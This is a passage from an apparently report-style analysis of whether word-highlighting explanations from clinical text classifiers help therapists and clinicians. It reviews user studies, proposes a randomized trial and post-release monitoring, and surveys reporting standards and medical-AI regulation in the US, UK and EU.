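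Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four cases, two with the program and two without. They were right in 57 per cent of decisions with it and 67 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the program's suggestion was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four of their decisions and fully trained clinicians in two of six. Confidence was about as high when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right.

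In one of the cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The program suggested no autism, and two of the six clinicians who used it decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same record without it. These numbers are tiny, and the study can't separate the effect of the underlining from that of the suggested diagnosis. Still, the case shows how an explanation can accurately reflect a program's rule and leave readers with the wrong answer, so passing the deletion tests in step 3 cannot replace the user study in step 7.

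Asking clinicians whether highlighted text looks informative is not enough either. For *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), a physician reviewed passages that four methods selected to justify 100 predicted hospital codes. He found 46 of the passages chosen by attention informative, 41 from logistic regression and 36 from a network without attention. He also found 48 informative from the fourth method, which only looked for words similar to the code's official description. That method did not use the classifier, so its passages could not explain how the classifier worked. The comparison slightly favoured it, because the researchers left out cases in which it found no matching words.

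### The case for explanations and the case for validation

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three types of advice from GPT-4. Those who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors.

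The radiologists with explanations also received better advice, which may account for part of that advantage. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave the standard answer. After adjustment for differences between the radiologists, the gain over the standard answer was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081). Unlike shading on a word like "worried", a step-by-step explanation also contains an argument that an expert can check, for example by looking for a reported finding on the scan.

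Other studies find little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat-maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies, none of which measured whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

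Explanations may also matter for trust. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who tried a program that predicts the right treatment from patients' questionnaires. The psychologists valued seeing which answers counted for and against each prediction, and how uncertain the program was. Attention weights can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction, or how uncertain the classifier is. The psychologists would rely on the program only for low-risk tasks, such as preparing for a screening interview, and wanted continuing evidence of how well it worked. The interviews did not test whether their trust was justified.

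In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a prediction about an individual patient. They recommend testing models thoroughly on data from inside and outside the institution that built them, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* applies the same argument to mental health.

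*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the reply that a simplification can still explain something. The ideal gas law leaves out most of what molecules do but still helps people understand gases. However, physicists know when the gas law fails because they have compared it with measurements, and nobody has done the equivalent for the journal word table.

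A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass validation at a second site if that site uses the same exercises or interview questions. Word scores helped researchers discover such a shortcut in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. On this evidence, developers should use word scores to look for problems, but a service should show the scores to therapists only if a user study finds that they improve decisions.

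### A trial of highlighted journals

Such a study could randomly assign therapists to see journal entries alone, entries with an alert, entries with an alert and the classifier's top words, or entries with an alert and randomly highlighted words. If therapists are as confident and accurate with random highlights as with the classifier's top words, the choice of words contributes nothing.

The entries should produce the same proportion of false alerts as the service expects in practice, which is 58 per cent of all alerts at the site with 10 per cent negative entries. If nearly every alert in the study were correct, therapists would do well by accepting them, and persuasive highlights would look helpful. Therapists should record their own judgement before seeing the alert, given what Xu and colleagues found about the order.

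Suppose therapists accept 40 per cent of false alerts when they see no highlights, and the service hopes highlights will reduce this to 25 per cent. It would need about 150 decisions on false alerts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each therapist makes many of the decisions.

### Watching for changes after release

After release, the share of flagged entries is the easiest figure to track. If 10 per cent of entries are negative, the classifier should flag about 20 per cent of all entries. A rise to 30 per cent could mean that patients are doing worse, or that the programme has introduced a new worry log.

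People need to read a sample of entries, including unflagged ones, because otherwise nobody will find the negative entries that the classifier missed. About 2 per cent of unflagged entries would be negative at this site, so a random sample of 500 unflagged entries would contain around ten negative ones. That is enough to notice a serious failure but too few to detect a small decline.

If developers retrain the classifier, the service should repeat the tests of word scores and negation even if accuracy stays the same. The attention weights may have shifted, and therapists used to the old highlights would have no warning.

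### Reporting standards and regulation

None of the main reporting guidelines or laws requires a score for each word. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, including how they tested it. TRIPOD-LLM does the same for studies that use large language models, and DECIDE-AI covers the first small evaluations of AI decision support with real clinicians. All three cover only reporting, so a study could follow them fully and still show that a classifier is not good enough to use.

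In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The University of Michigan notes that the Food and Drug Administration has also called on developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Highlighted words would serve that aim poorly if the prediction did not depend on them. The exemption does not cover software that gives its recommendations directly to patients, which matters for the automatic feedback that Shickel and colleagues propose.

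Under 2025 guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, whether a digital mental-health product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose and on what the software does. A journal that only stores entries may therefore be classified differently from one that analyses them to detect a disorder or guide treatment. This is another reason to write down the intended use first.

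The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. For certain high-risk uses, it also gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. The Act does not explicitly require this explanation to identify individual words, and *The Right to Explanation in AI* finds no international consensus on what such a right requires.

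The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a service needs to check the current timetable before planning a release. There is also little precedent. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, only one decision-support system based on a large language model had medical-device status in the European Union in January 2026, and no medical device for mental health used such a model.
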